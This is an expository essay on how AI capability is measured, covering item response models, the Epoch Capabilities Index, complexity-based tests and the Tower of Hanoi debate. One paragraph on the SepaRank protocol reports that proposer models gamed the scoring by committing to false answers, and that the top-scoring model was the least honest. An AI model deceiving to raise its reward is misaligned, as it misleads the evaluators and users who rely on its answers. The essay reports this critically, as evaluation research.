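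All of this holds only if the model fits, and real items often differ in how sharply they separate subjects. Most testers therefore give each item its own slope:

log-odds of success = slope × (ability − difficulty)

The gap between A and B on an item is now the slope times the difference in ability. If their abilities still differ by 1.1, A's odds are nine times B's on an item with a slope of 2, but only about 1.7 times B's on an item with a slope of 0.5.

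Even the items' order of difficulty can then depend on the subject. Suppose two items both have a difficulty of 0, but one is steep (slope 2) and the other shallow (slope ½). A subject with an ability of −1 solves the steep item 12% of the time and the shallow one 38% of the time, while a subject with an ability of 1 solves them 88% and 62% of the time. A group of weak subjects would therefore rank the steep item as the harder of the two, and a group of strong subjects would rank it as the easier.

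Slopes also leave the unit undetermined. If we double every ability and difficulty and halve every slope, all the predictions stay the same. Testers commonly fix the unit by setting the standard deviation of the tested group's abilities to 1, which makes the unit depend on that group again.

Slopes do not help when different subjects find different questions hard for reasons other than ability. In Burden's example, people may find it easier to name the capitals of countries near their own. An item response model with one ability assigns a single difficulty to "What is the capital of France?", although the question may be easy for a Belgian and hard for a Bolivian. Language models have learned from different data and differ in similar ways.

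### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known attempt to put AI systems on one scale with an item response model is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as combining scores from 41 benchmarks, so that people can compare models released years apart even when no single benchmark is informative about both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying method. It treats each benchmark as if it were one large item:

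expected score = σ(slope of benchmark × (capability of model − difficulty of benchmark))

Here σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into a proportion between 0 and 1. The formula is the slope version of Rasch's model, with a benchmark score in place of the chance of success on one item.

Nobody knows the capabilities or the difficulties beforehand, so a computer looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores together. Models that took several benchmarks let us compare the difficulties of those benchmarks. Suppose that all slopes are 1 and that a model scores 90% on benchmark X and 50% on benchmark Y. Its odds of success are 9 to 1 on X and even on Y, so Y must be 2.2 units harder than X, where 2.2 is the natural logarithm of 9. A second model scores 75% on Y and 25% on benchmark Z, so Z must be 2.2 units harder than Y. The first model has never taken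 Z, but we can now predict that it would score about 10%.

The chain also shows how one result can affect the predictions for other models. If the second model had seen some of Y's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 50% on Y, Z would be only 1.1 units harder than Y. The first model's predicted score on Z would then be 25% instead of 10%.

Epoch AI needs a zero and a unit to turn the fitted numbers into an index. It sets both by fixing the scores of two models, as one of its researchers explained under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, gets 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, gets 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between these two models, much as a degree Celsius was once a hundredth of the gap between the freezing and boiling points of water.

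Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Epoch AI's September 2026 table with 162.5, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with 161.6. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the scores do not show which of the three was best. The newest models in the table came out in mid-August, so GPT-6 Astra is missing. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year.

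### Old models with new scores

A model's score on the index can change even when the model hasn't. The scores below come from the September table and an earlier Epoch AI table whose newest models date from December 2025.

| Model | Earlier table | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (fixed) | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 | 143.0 |
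| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (fixed) | 130.0 | 130.0 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 have swapped places. LLaMA-7B has gained 4.5 points, even though Meta finished training its weights before February 2023. These shifts are within the uncertainty that Epoch AI reports, and near the top they are small. New models, new benchmarks and new results for old models can all change the fit, and the tables don't show how much of the movement came from each.

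When the scores of two models are fixed, any change in the estimated distance between them changes every other model's score. Suppose the raw fit puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.2, GPT-5 at 2.8 and a newer model at 3.2. The two fixed models are 20 points apart on the final scale, so one raw unit is worth 20 ÷ 1.6 = 12.5 points, and the newer model gets 155. If Epoch AI then adds some benchmarks and the new fit moves GPT-5 to 2.6 while leaving the others where they were, a raw unit is worth 14.3 points. The newer model's score rises to 158.6, even though it has answered no new questions.

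For the same reason, the two fixed models have no uncertainty intervals in the table. Their uncertainty is included in the other models' intervals, which tend to be wider for models further from the fixed points. GPT-5.1, half a point from GPT-5, has an interval about 2 points wide, while Claude Fable 5's is 6 points wide. The interval for StableLM-Tuned-Alpha, a weak early model with a score of 54, runs from 33 to 72.

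Even the anchor, GPT-5, is not quite a single system, because it can run with different amounts of reasoning. The researcher's explanation assigned the score of 150 to the medium setting, but the earlier table assigns it to the high setting.

### Where do the equal steps come from?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes absolute ECI values as meaningless by themselves but comparisons between models as meaningful. It also describes the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" wherever it occurs. In Stevens's terms, this makes the ECI an interval scale, and people rely on this property when they use the ECI to judge whether AI progress is speeding up. The main objection is that the equal intervals come from the assumed curve, not from the data.

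A change of notation is enough to show this. Take the simple version of the model with all slopes equal to 1, and replace every capability and difficulty by its exponential. The formula becomes:

expected score = capability ÷ (capability + difficulty)

The new scale predicts exactly the same scores as the old one, but it moves three models from 0, 1 and 2 to 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Progress that was steady on the old scale is accelerating on the new one. No benchmark result could favour one scale over the other.

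A different S-shaped curve would also change the intervals. Testers have long used the cumulative normal curve as an alternative to the logistic one, and the two can be scaled to match closely in the middle. But on the logistic curve, going from 99% to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 73%, while on the normal curve it takes only about 1.2 times as large a gain. Analysts rarely have enough data near 100% to tell which curve is right, and many of the best models' scores on older benchmarks are in that range.

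Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, has made a more general version of this complaint about his own field since the 1990s. He argues that psychometricians assume abilities are quantities, as length is, and build that assumption into their models instead of testing it. The assumption can be tested in principle. Suppose system A does as well on item 2 as system B does on item 1, and B does as well on item 3 as system C does on item 2. If success depends only on ability minus difficulty, then A must do as well on item 3 as C does on item 1. If real success rates clearly fail this check, changing the curve won't help, because the check depends only on which success rates are equal, not on the curve's shape. If they pass many such checks, it becomes much more reasonable to treat differences in ability as real differences, at least for answering that kind of item. The data behind the ECI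 are poorly suited to such checks, since most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, and the index reduces each benchmark to one number.

The objection doesn't make every trend on the index arbitrary. Redrawing the scale smoothly can turn steady progress into gradual acceleration, but it can't remove a sudden change of speed. If the rate jumps from 6 to 14 points a year, the rates just before and just after the jump will have the same ratio on any smoothly redrawn scale. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in 2024 in the time horizons measured by the evaluator METR, which express the length of tasks as the time humans take to do them. This acceleration was smaller than the ECI's (40% rather than 90%) and came six months later.

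### Benchmarks that follow the models

A sudden change in the trend could still come from the benchmarks rather than the models. Benchmark designers, like designers of tests for ranking people, favour items that separate the current test-takers, so benchmarks and models develop together.

Differences in the slopes of benchmarks' curves are one way this can happen. Epoch AI notes that on a benchmark with a steep curve, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score, whereas a benchmark with a shallow curve can distinguish models over a wider range. If newer benchmarks are steeper, scores on them will rise faster even when capability grows at the same rate as before. The fitting procedure is supposed to detect and correct for this, but it can do so only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same basic curve, apart from being shifted and stretched.

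The choice of benchmarks can also change what the scale measures. If designers add mostly programming benchmarks, models that are strong in programming move up the scale, and the index's "general capability" comes to mean mostly programming. The scoring model was supposed to keep the mix of items from affecting scores, but it fails here because a single ability cannot represent two skills that vary separately.

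Many test designers turned to mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning at about the time reasoning models appeared, and these models are especially good at such tasks. The 2024 acceleration may therefore be partly real and partly a result of this change in the tests. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so its data can't fully separate the two explanations.

Epoch AI has planned for some of this disagreement. Its researcher wrote at the launch that users would be able to choose their own subset of benchmarks and see how the scores changed. A trend that appeared with every reasonable subset would be better evidence than a narrow uncertainty interval around one set. Epoch AI also publishes a chart that converts an ECI value back into an expected score on each benchmark, so a reader who knows what a benchmark contains can picture what a model at 160 does well. Interpreting scores this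 way hardly depends on the scale having equal intervals.

### Anchoring on items instead of models

Fixing two models gives the scores a familiar range and stops the whole scale from drifting, but the distance between the two models still depends on which benchmarks are in the fit. Commercial models also make poor long-term standards because once a company withdraws one, nobody outside the company can run it on a new benchmark. New benchmarks can then connect to it only through other models.

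Examination boards usually anchor on items. They estimate the difficulties and slopes of a set of questions once, freeze those values, and reuse some of the questions in later tests. A new test-taker's ability is then estimated from its own answers and the frozen values, so it can't change anyone else's score. An AI evaluator could do the same with a few thousand well-studied tasks. The unit would still reflect the original group of models, but testing more models wouldn't change it.

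The anchor items would not stay useful for long, however. When a system solves all of them, the best estimate of its ability is infinite, so evaluators need harder items and have to link them to the old ones through systems that do reasonably well on both. Each link adds error. If every link has an independent standard error of one point, the standard error after nine links is three points, about as large as the September gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.5. Items also leak into training data. A leaked item becomes easier for new systems while its difficulty rating stays fixed, so those systems appear more capable than they are. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping the items secret, but secrecy makes it harder for others to check them.

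Human results could also serve as reference points on the index, but they would only show where people fall on it and could not make its intervals equal. Another approach drops the joint fit. Raters score each item's demands from a written rubric, and a system's ability is estimated from its own successes and failures, without using other systems' results.

### What if nobody can write the questions?

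All these repairs assume that someone can supply hard items with known answers. In *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue that this will fail once AI systems surpass the people who examine them, because a weaker examiner may not know which tasks are hard or whether an answer is right. They consider this problem inherent in absolute scales and recommend accepting relative ones. Models would set questions for each other, and a question would be good if it distinguished between the solvers.

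The group's post *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale* describes their protocol, SepaRank. One model, the proposer, asks a question with two possible answers and commits to one of them. Several other models, the solvers, each report a probability for that answer. The proposer earns more when the reported probabilities are more widely spread. The solvers are scored against the committed answer, so no judge has to decide what is true. Each solver loses the squared difference between 1 and the probability it reported, which is 0.01 for a report of 90%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.81 for 10%.

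Rewarding spread is meant to discourage trick questions. A proposer could stump every solver by asking for a number it has picked, but capable solvers would all report having no idea, so their probabilities would be nearly identical and the proposer would receive almost no reward.

The group tried the protocol on eleven models in ten games of twenty rounds each. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places and GPT-4o mini came last. SepaRank scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks. That is encouraging, but eleven models is a small sample, and they differ so widely in ability, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, that most sensible tests would rank them similarly. The correlation also can't show that the method works above the human level, because people wrote the benchmarks used to check it.

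More worryingly, proposers in the games could gain by committing to false answers. In one version, they wrote short programs and committed to what each program would output. They committed to the true output 87% of the time, but false commitments earned 2.4 times as much, and the best-scoring model, GPT-5.5, was also the least honest. In the version with ordinary questions, one model asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". Solvers began to study each proposer's habits. One of them correctly stopped trying to work out what year it was and instead predicted which year its opponent would claim. The protocol rewards skill at predicting other models, which may well be related to general ability but is different from knowing the answers.

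The scores are also relative to the models tested, by design. In each round, SepaRank converts a model's results into standard deviations above or below the field's average, as an IQ test does. The group suggests giving more weight to the strongest models so that proposers concentrate on separating them. This would tie the scale even more closely to the models currently at the top. The group also proposes a version with Elo-style updates, which would avoid rerunning every game when a model joins, but neither change would make it possible to tell from a score what a model can do.

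*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps scores tied to whether answers are correct. Its models also set questions for one another, but an answer counts as correct only if no opponent can convincingly prove it wrong, and people make the final judgment. A person who could never have found a mistake may still be able to check it once a model has pointed it out. Each model receives one Bradley–Terry rating for solving questions and another for setting them, but both ratings are still relative.

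Comparing two superhuman systems with each other is probably the quickest way to find out which is stronger, but absolute scales may still work at that level. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) concludes that benchmarks for AI agents often stop separating the best systems because the marking is too coarse, even though the tasks could still separate them. If two programs both pass all the tests, a pass mark can't distinguish them, but an evaluator can still measure how fast each one runs compared with a reference program, even if no person could write the faster one.

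*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) rejects the premise more directly, describing how a weak examiner can generate problems of graded difficulty for much stronger systems. People can pose and check many problems that they can't solve. Solving each of the examiner's problems means reversing a known process, which may be very hard, but a small language model can verify the answer. The examiner sets the difficulty when constructing the problem, so the grading doesn't need a population of solvers.

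## Can difficulty be computed from the task itself?

A teacher can grade the difficulty of a multiplication problem by counting its digits, before anyone attempts it. A scale built this way would depend as little as possible on the population tested. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to extend this idea to problems in general. Most have used a branch of computer science that measures how much information an object contains.

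### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints it:

K(x) = length of the shortest program that outputs x

A million repetitions of "ab" have very low complexity because a short loop can print them all, while a million random letters have high complexity because any program that prints them must contain nearly the whole text.

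This measure seems promising for puzzles about patterns. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) discusses the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then 58. Testers mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler. Simplicity therefore determines the right answer, and it may also indicate how hard that answer is to find.

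Unfortunately, nobody can compute K in general. To show that a program is the shortest, one has to rule out all the shorter ones, and some of those may still be running. There is no general way to tell whether such a program will eventually print the string or run for ever. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a variant that charges for running time as well as length:

Kt(x) = the smallest value, over all programs that output x, of: length + log₂(number of steps)

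Suppose one program for a string is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, while another is 25 bits long and takes four. Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its number of steps gives 20 + 10 = 30 for the first and 25 + 2 = 27 for the second, so Kt is at most 27. Any program still running after 2²⁷ steps will exceed 27 on time alone, so we can stop it, and the search ends.

Both measures also depend on the programming language, or in formal terms the reference machine. A language with a built-in command for the alphabet in reverse makes some letter series shorter to describe. But any general-purpose language can run another's programs with a translator, so the K of any string can't differ between the two languages by more than the length of a translator. A thousand-bit translator makes little difference to a string with a complexity of a million bits, but it could make a great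 deal of difference to a puzzle with a complexity of nine.

### Letter series with computed grades

In the late 1990s, José Hernández-Orallo used Levin's measure to build the C-test. Its items look like the letter series in IQ tests, but a computer generates them and calculates their complexity.

| Complexity | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
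| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The first series takes every third letter. The second interleaves two series, one going forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e, g) and the other going backwards one at a time (a, z, y, x). Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) explain in *Measuring universal intelligence* that the pattern had to account for every letter, and that no other pattern of similar complexity could fit. These requirements leave less room for argument about the answer. They also reduce, but don't remove, the test's dependence on the choice of reference machine.

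The test has the same number of series at each level of complexity, chosen at random. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, gives the scoring rule:

score = sum over all levels *h* of: *h*ᵉ × share of series solved at level *h*

The exponent *e* determines how much the harder levels count. If someone solves every series at levels 7, 8 and 9, half of those at level 10 and none above that, their score is 3.5 with *e* = 0, which counts all levels equally, and 7 + 8 + 9 + 5 = 29 with *e* = 1. Other people's results don't affect either score, but choosing a high *e* favours people who do well on the hardest series, just as adding hard items does.

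In preliminary experiments, people solved fewer series as the complexity rose, and those who did well on the C-test also tended to do well on an ordinary IQ test. This is encouraging because the grades had been calculated without any human data. But the published accounts are vague about the size of the effects. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call the correlation with IQ "high" without giving a figure. *C-tests revisited* plots human success from level 7 to level 14 and describes it as very small from level 8 onwards, which is odd, because most adults could surely solve the level-9 example in the table.

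Hernández-Orallo had planned to give the C-test to machines too, before Sanghi and Dowe's Perl program achieved a near-average score on IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo trace the program's design to the observation that most IQ questions come in a small number of formats. The C-test has only a couple. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that it could not cover the whole of intelligence. Its grades might measure the difficulty of letter series well, but a specialised program could solve increasingly difficult series without being able to do anything else.

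Another complaint is that computed complexity doesn't account for how people look for patterns. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* describes a program that searches only for rules that a simple, resource-limited model of human thinking could handle. It solved 28 of 38 number series from an IQ test, above the human average. The mathematics packages Maple and Mathematica solved nine each, and WolframAlpha solved twelve. So human-like limits can help a program find the answer the testers intended. The result doesn't show that the restricted measure predicts which series people find hard, and a scale based on that measure would have a model of human thinking built into it.

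### Legg and Hutter's formula

A letter series does not change while the subject thinks about it, but most of what we call intelligent behaviour involves acting and dealing with the consequences. Legg and Hutter therefore replaced the series with environments. At each turn, the environment sends the subject, or "agent", an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, but if they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

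Their formula combines an agent's results in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ is its "universal intelligence". E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of that environment, and 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. The environments can't all have the same weight because there are infinitely many of them.

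For instance, environments with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns the full reward in the first two and nothing in the third scores 0.375 across them, while an agent that earns the full reward only in the third scores about 0.001. Legg and Hutter therefore expected Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, to have very low universal intelligence. They expected it to score below a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards in the past, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment.

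They count it as a merit that the value is "independent of the performance of other possible agents". The value cannot be computed because it depends on K, and they present it as a definition of intelligence that practical tests might approximate.

The weights measure how complex an environment is, which is not the same as how hard it is. Legg and Hutter point out that an environment can be intricate but give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They suggest that a problem is hard when its simplest good solution is complex. They still weight each environment by its own complexity, because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition. If this criticism is right, there is no particular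 reason for the weights to halve with each added bit of complexity instead of falling more slowly or not at all.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe calculate that the halving would give some 95% of the total weight to about 16 environments with a complexity of four bits or less. Many such environments are useless for testing anyone, for example because they always return the same reward. Someone brilliant at complex problems but careless with trivial ones would score poorly.

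### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried to turn the definition into a test for people, apes and machines. They wanted it to work for any level of ability and any speed, and to give a rough score if the tester stopped early and a better one if they carried on, so they called it an "anytime" test. Like a computerised exam that adjusts its difficulty to the candidate, it moves towards the complexity at which the subject's results are informative.

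They also changed the environments and the scoring:

- The subject's actions must always be able to make a difference to later rewards, so that nobody gets stuck in a heaven or a hell.
- Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must expect an average of 0. A positive average therefore means that the subject has done better than chance.
- The measure of complexity includes the logarithm of the environment's longest response time, which keeps the subject from waiting hours for a reply.

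Most of the scales discussed so far lack a meaningful zero point. In an example that does have one, a robot chooses between three buttons, gaining a point for pressing the one under a white ball and losing a point for pressing the one under a black ball. The balls appear in some positions more often than others. Always pressing the first button earns an average of 0.5 per turn, always pressing either of the others earns −0.25, and pressing at random earns 0. Zero has the same meaning for every kind of subject, but it marks random behaviour rather than an absence of ability.

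The anYnt project aimed to create a universal, formal and practical test for higher animals, humans and machines, according to its *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page. The project ran from September 2009 to December 2011 and produced an instructive experiment.

### Twenty people against a table of numbers

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified, non-adaptive version of the test to 20 PhD students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department. They gave the same tasks to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation.

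Each subject moved around a small set of connected cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, repeated a fixed sequence of moves through the same cells, leaving behind positive and negative rewards respectively. The subject had to work out which character was which and follow Good. The seven exercises used three to nine cells and had 350 moves in total, which took a person roughly 20 minutes. The human version used neutral symbols and coloured squares, so that people could not tell which character to avoid from a symbol such as a skull and crossbones.

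The people's average reward was 0.237 and Q-learning's was 0.259, a difference that chance could easily explain. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took the result as evidence against the test, because they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent.

The experiment favoured the algorithm in some ways. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning and kept a good one. They could also wipe its memory between exercises, while people carried habits from one exercise to the next. But longer sessions might have helped Q-learning even more, since it learns slowly and the people found some of the complex patterns very difficult.

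Computed complexity predicted difficulty to some extent. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil followed and measuring the length of the result. As this length increased, rewards fell for both people (correlation −0.26) and Q-learning (−0.44). Complexity therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in human rewards and about 20% of the variation in the algorithm's (the squares of the correlations). The number of cells, a cruder measure, had no significant effect.

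Scoring a test without reference to a population does not ensure that it samples the right abilities. These tasks had a theoretical basis and the same rules for everyone, and the grades were not derived from any population, yet the score did not distinguish academics from a lookup table. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected that the choice of environments explained this result. Tasks drawn in this way mostly have very simple patterns and leave no room for rich interaction. The researchers wanted future tests to give more weight to building on earlier knowledge, social abilities and surroundings that react to what the subject does.

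### The choice of reference machine

The most damaging theoretical objection to Legg and Hutter's formula came from one of its inventors. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that changing the reference machine can reorder agents almost arbitrarily. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described before the formula existed. Legg and Hutter developed the formula from AIXI's equations, so AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence as long as agent and scorer use the same reference machine. If the scorer uses a different machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, any computable behaviour, however foolish, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.

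The same kind of trick can raise Deep Blue's ranking. Suppose the one-bit program "1" produces the game of chess on a new reference machine, and every other environment requires ten zeros followed by its ordinary program. The machine is still universal, because it can produce every environment the original could. But chess now has a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together have a weight of no more than 1/1,024. Deep Blue now easily outscores the program with the table of past rewards, even though neither program has changed.

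The translator argument offers little protection. It limits the difference in complexity to a fixed number of bits, but each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so a ten-bit difference can change a weight a thousandfold. In *C-tests revisited*, published the same year, Hernández-Orallo similarly observed that the formula can lead to virtually any performance measure, depending on the machine.

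Legg and Hutter saw part of the problem in 2007 and proposed allowing only very simple reference machines, for example by limiting the number of states and symbols in a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer). They expected that switching between simple machines would have little effect on how highly intelligent agents rank, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to choose one machine. Their proposal is a sensible way to exclude contrived machines like the one with built-in chess. It helps less when two reasonable machines give different results, and somebody still has to decide how to measure simplicity.

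Hernández-Orallo's remedy was to go back to the C-test's approach and group tasks by difficulty before combining the results. He defined difficulty by the solution:

difficulty of a task = length of the shortest policy that achieves an acceptable result on it

The difficulty of a task can be defined as the length in bits of the shortest good enough policy, where a policy is a program for choosing actions. An elaborate environment that always gives a reward is then easy, as it should be, because a policy that does nothing is good enough. A tester can give each level of difficulty the same weight, so that a handful of trivial tasks doesn't dominate the total. The definition also guarantees that an agent whose program is 80 bits long will fail every task with a difficulty above 80, since otherwise the agent would be a shorter solution. This guarantee is useless for a language model with hundreds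 of billions of parameters, because the length of its program far exceeds the difficulty of any task we could set.

Difficulty still depends on the reference machine under this definition, but the dependence is less harmful. If the translators between two machines are each at most 1,000 bits long, two tasks are guaranteed to keep their order whenever their difficulties differ by more than 2,000 bits. The C-test's levels run only from 7 to 14, so they have no such guarantee. To check their order, a tester would have to grade the same series on several reasonable machines and compare the results, much as Thurstone wanted pacifists and militarists to sort the same opinions.

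### Predicting difficulty from features of the item

Educational testers looked for a few features of a test item that predict how hard it is, a more modest goal than finding a universal measure of complexity.

In 1973 the Austrian psychologist Gerhard Fischer published the linear logistic test model, an extension of the Rasch model. It breaks an item's difficulty down into the mental operations needed to solve it:

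difficulty = constant + sum over operations of: weight of operation × number of times the item requires it

Fischer applied it to school calculus. If using the product rule adds 0.8 to a problem's difficulty and using the chain rule adds 1.2, a problem that needs each of them once should be 2.0 units harder than one that needs neither. A tester can predict this before any pupil has seen the problem. But testers estimate the weights themselves from pupils' successes and failures on earlier problems.

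The Lexile scale, which American schools use to match books to readers, works similarly. A computer grades a text by the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words. A reader whose score equals the text's grade should understand about 75% of it. The publisher can grade a new book in seconds without testing it on readers, so the grade doesn't depend on who reads it. The scale's designers needed readers only once, to find out how much sentence length and word rarity matter.

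Weights obtained from people may not suit other subjects. Rare words are much harder for a ten-year-old than for a language model trained on much of the internet. The features can also miss what makes a text hard for anyone. "I think, therefore I am" is one short sentence of five common words, but the idea it expresses is hard to understand.

Lexin Zhou and colleagues applied this approach to AI in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. For additions, they graded difficulty by the number of carries, the times a digit is carried into the next column. Adding 222,222 to 111,111 requires none and adding 1 to 999,999 requires six, although both additions involve a six-digit number. For anagrams, they used the number of letters. Language models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families did worse as the number of carries increased, as people would expect. But they also made mistakes on easy additions, and there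 was no difficulty level below which users could trust them.

A carry is a step in the addition method taught in schools. The number of carries measures a sum's difficulty for a subject that uses this method, or a similar one, and occasionally makes mistakes. A model that passes the sum to a calculator doesn't carry, so the number of carries doesn't predict whether it will answer correctly.

### The Tower of Hanoi

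The most prominent argument so far about computed difficulty was over the same question. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

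The models did well on small puzzles and failed completely on large ones. Near the point of failure, they reasoned in fewer words, although they were allowed more. The Apple team interpreted this as a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

Critics answered that the models had to write out every move. At about ten tokens per move (a token is a word or part of a word), a fifteen-disk solution needs over 300,000 tokens, several times the models' output limit. One widely shared reply, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as an author, reported that models could solve the fifteen-disk puzzle if allowed to write a program that printed the moves. It also pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles the models had failed had no solution.

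The output limit explains only part of the failure. A ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens, which fitted within the limit, and the models were already failing at around that size. Occasional wrong moves explain more of it. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and one mistake ruins the solution, it will solve the seven-disk puzzle 88% of the time, the ten-disk puzzle 36% and the twelve-disk puzzle 2%. This looks like a sudden collapse on a plot, even though the model's accuracy per move is the same at every size.

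Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested this idea by splitting the twenty-disk puzzle into single moves, giving each move to a small language model and having several copies vote on it. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The Apple study's models are now several generations old, and GPT-6 Astra has since learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people need. The Apple results show what those models could do when writing out long solutions unaided, but they are weak evidence about the limits of AI today.

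The study also contains good evidence against comparing sizes across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. A simple rule gives every next move in the tower, while the river crossing requires a search for an order that doesn't leave the wrong people together on a bank. The model may also have seen many more towers than river crossings in training.

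Kolmogorov complexity (K) hardly rises as disks are added to the Tower of Hanoi, because one short program prints the solution for any number of disks. Levin's variant (Kt) rises by roughly one bit per disk, because it also includes the logarithm of the running time. Printing the 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks takes at least that many steps, and the logarithm of that number is about *n*. K is the better guide to how hard the method is to discover, but the number of moves better reflects how hard it is to carry out by hand without a mistake.

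### SuperARC

In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues return to the original programme to test current AI. They describe their test as open-ended, of increasing complexity and "human-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't rely on questions and expected answers chosen by people. A system must predict how a sequence continues or write a program that reproduces it. A short program that captures the sequence's rule scores higher than one that just prints a stored copy, because only the short program is a compressed model of the data.

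For short sequences, the group estimates complexity from the outputs of enormous numbers of very small Turing machines. A sequence that many of them print counts as simple. The group doesn't use ordinary compression software because it detects repetition well but misses many other rules. For example, the digits of π look random to a file compressor, although a short program can generate them. The group's method follows Legg and Hutter's suggestion to stick to simple machines, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

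When the test first appeared as a preprint in 2025, the language models of the time did poorly, and newer versions were not consistently better than older ones. The group's own method, which searches for short programs, beat them on short binary sequences. That comparison was hardly neutral, because the method uses the same theory of complexity as the scoring. As with the C-test, the scores also reveal little about a system's other abilities, since a program that searches efficiently for short rules might top the scale and be unable to summarise a letter.

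### When a larger problem is a harder one

Size is most reliable as a measure of difficulty within a single family of tasks, when every subject has to go through the steps the tester counts, as in long multiplication on paper or walking through a maze. Between families, equal size is weak evidence of equal difficulty. Multiplying two 300-digit primes takes about as long to write down as a problem as factoring their 600-digit product, but a laptop does the multiplication almost instantly, while factoring takes vastly longer by any published method.

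A measure of complexity can also fail within a family if the subject finds a shortcut or already knows the answer. A famous sequence such as the prime numbers takes some effort to define in a program, but a model that has seen it thousands of times will continue it easily. Computed difficulty helps testers reduce this problem because they can generate as many new items as they like at each level and keep them out of the training data.

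Results from real subjects are still needed to find out whether computed grades mean anything. A useful check is to plot each subject's success against the computed grade, separately for people and for several different kinds of machine. If success falls steadily for all of them, the grade probably captures something that makes the task hard for any solver. If it falls for people but stays flat for a system that writes its own programs, the grade measures how much work one particular method takes. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a sixth disk roughly doubles the work for someone moving the disks by hand, while a system that has written a program to solve the puzzle only has to change a 5 to a 6 in its input.

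## Do human working time and prediction error provide natural units?

Moves in a puzzle can be counted, but a move in one puzzle can be far harder than a move in another. Two other measures have units that apply across very different tasks: the time a person needs to do a task, in minutes or hours, and a language model's error in predicting text, in units called nats. Both have a true zero, which makes them ratio scales in Stevens's scheme, and neither stops at 100% as a test score does. Evaluators use both to track the strongest AI systems. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested prediction error as a basis for limiting AI progress.

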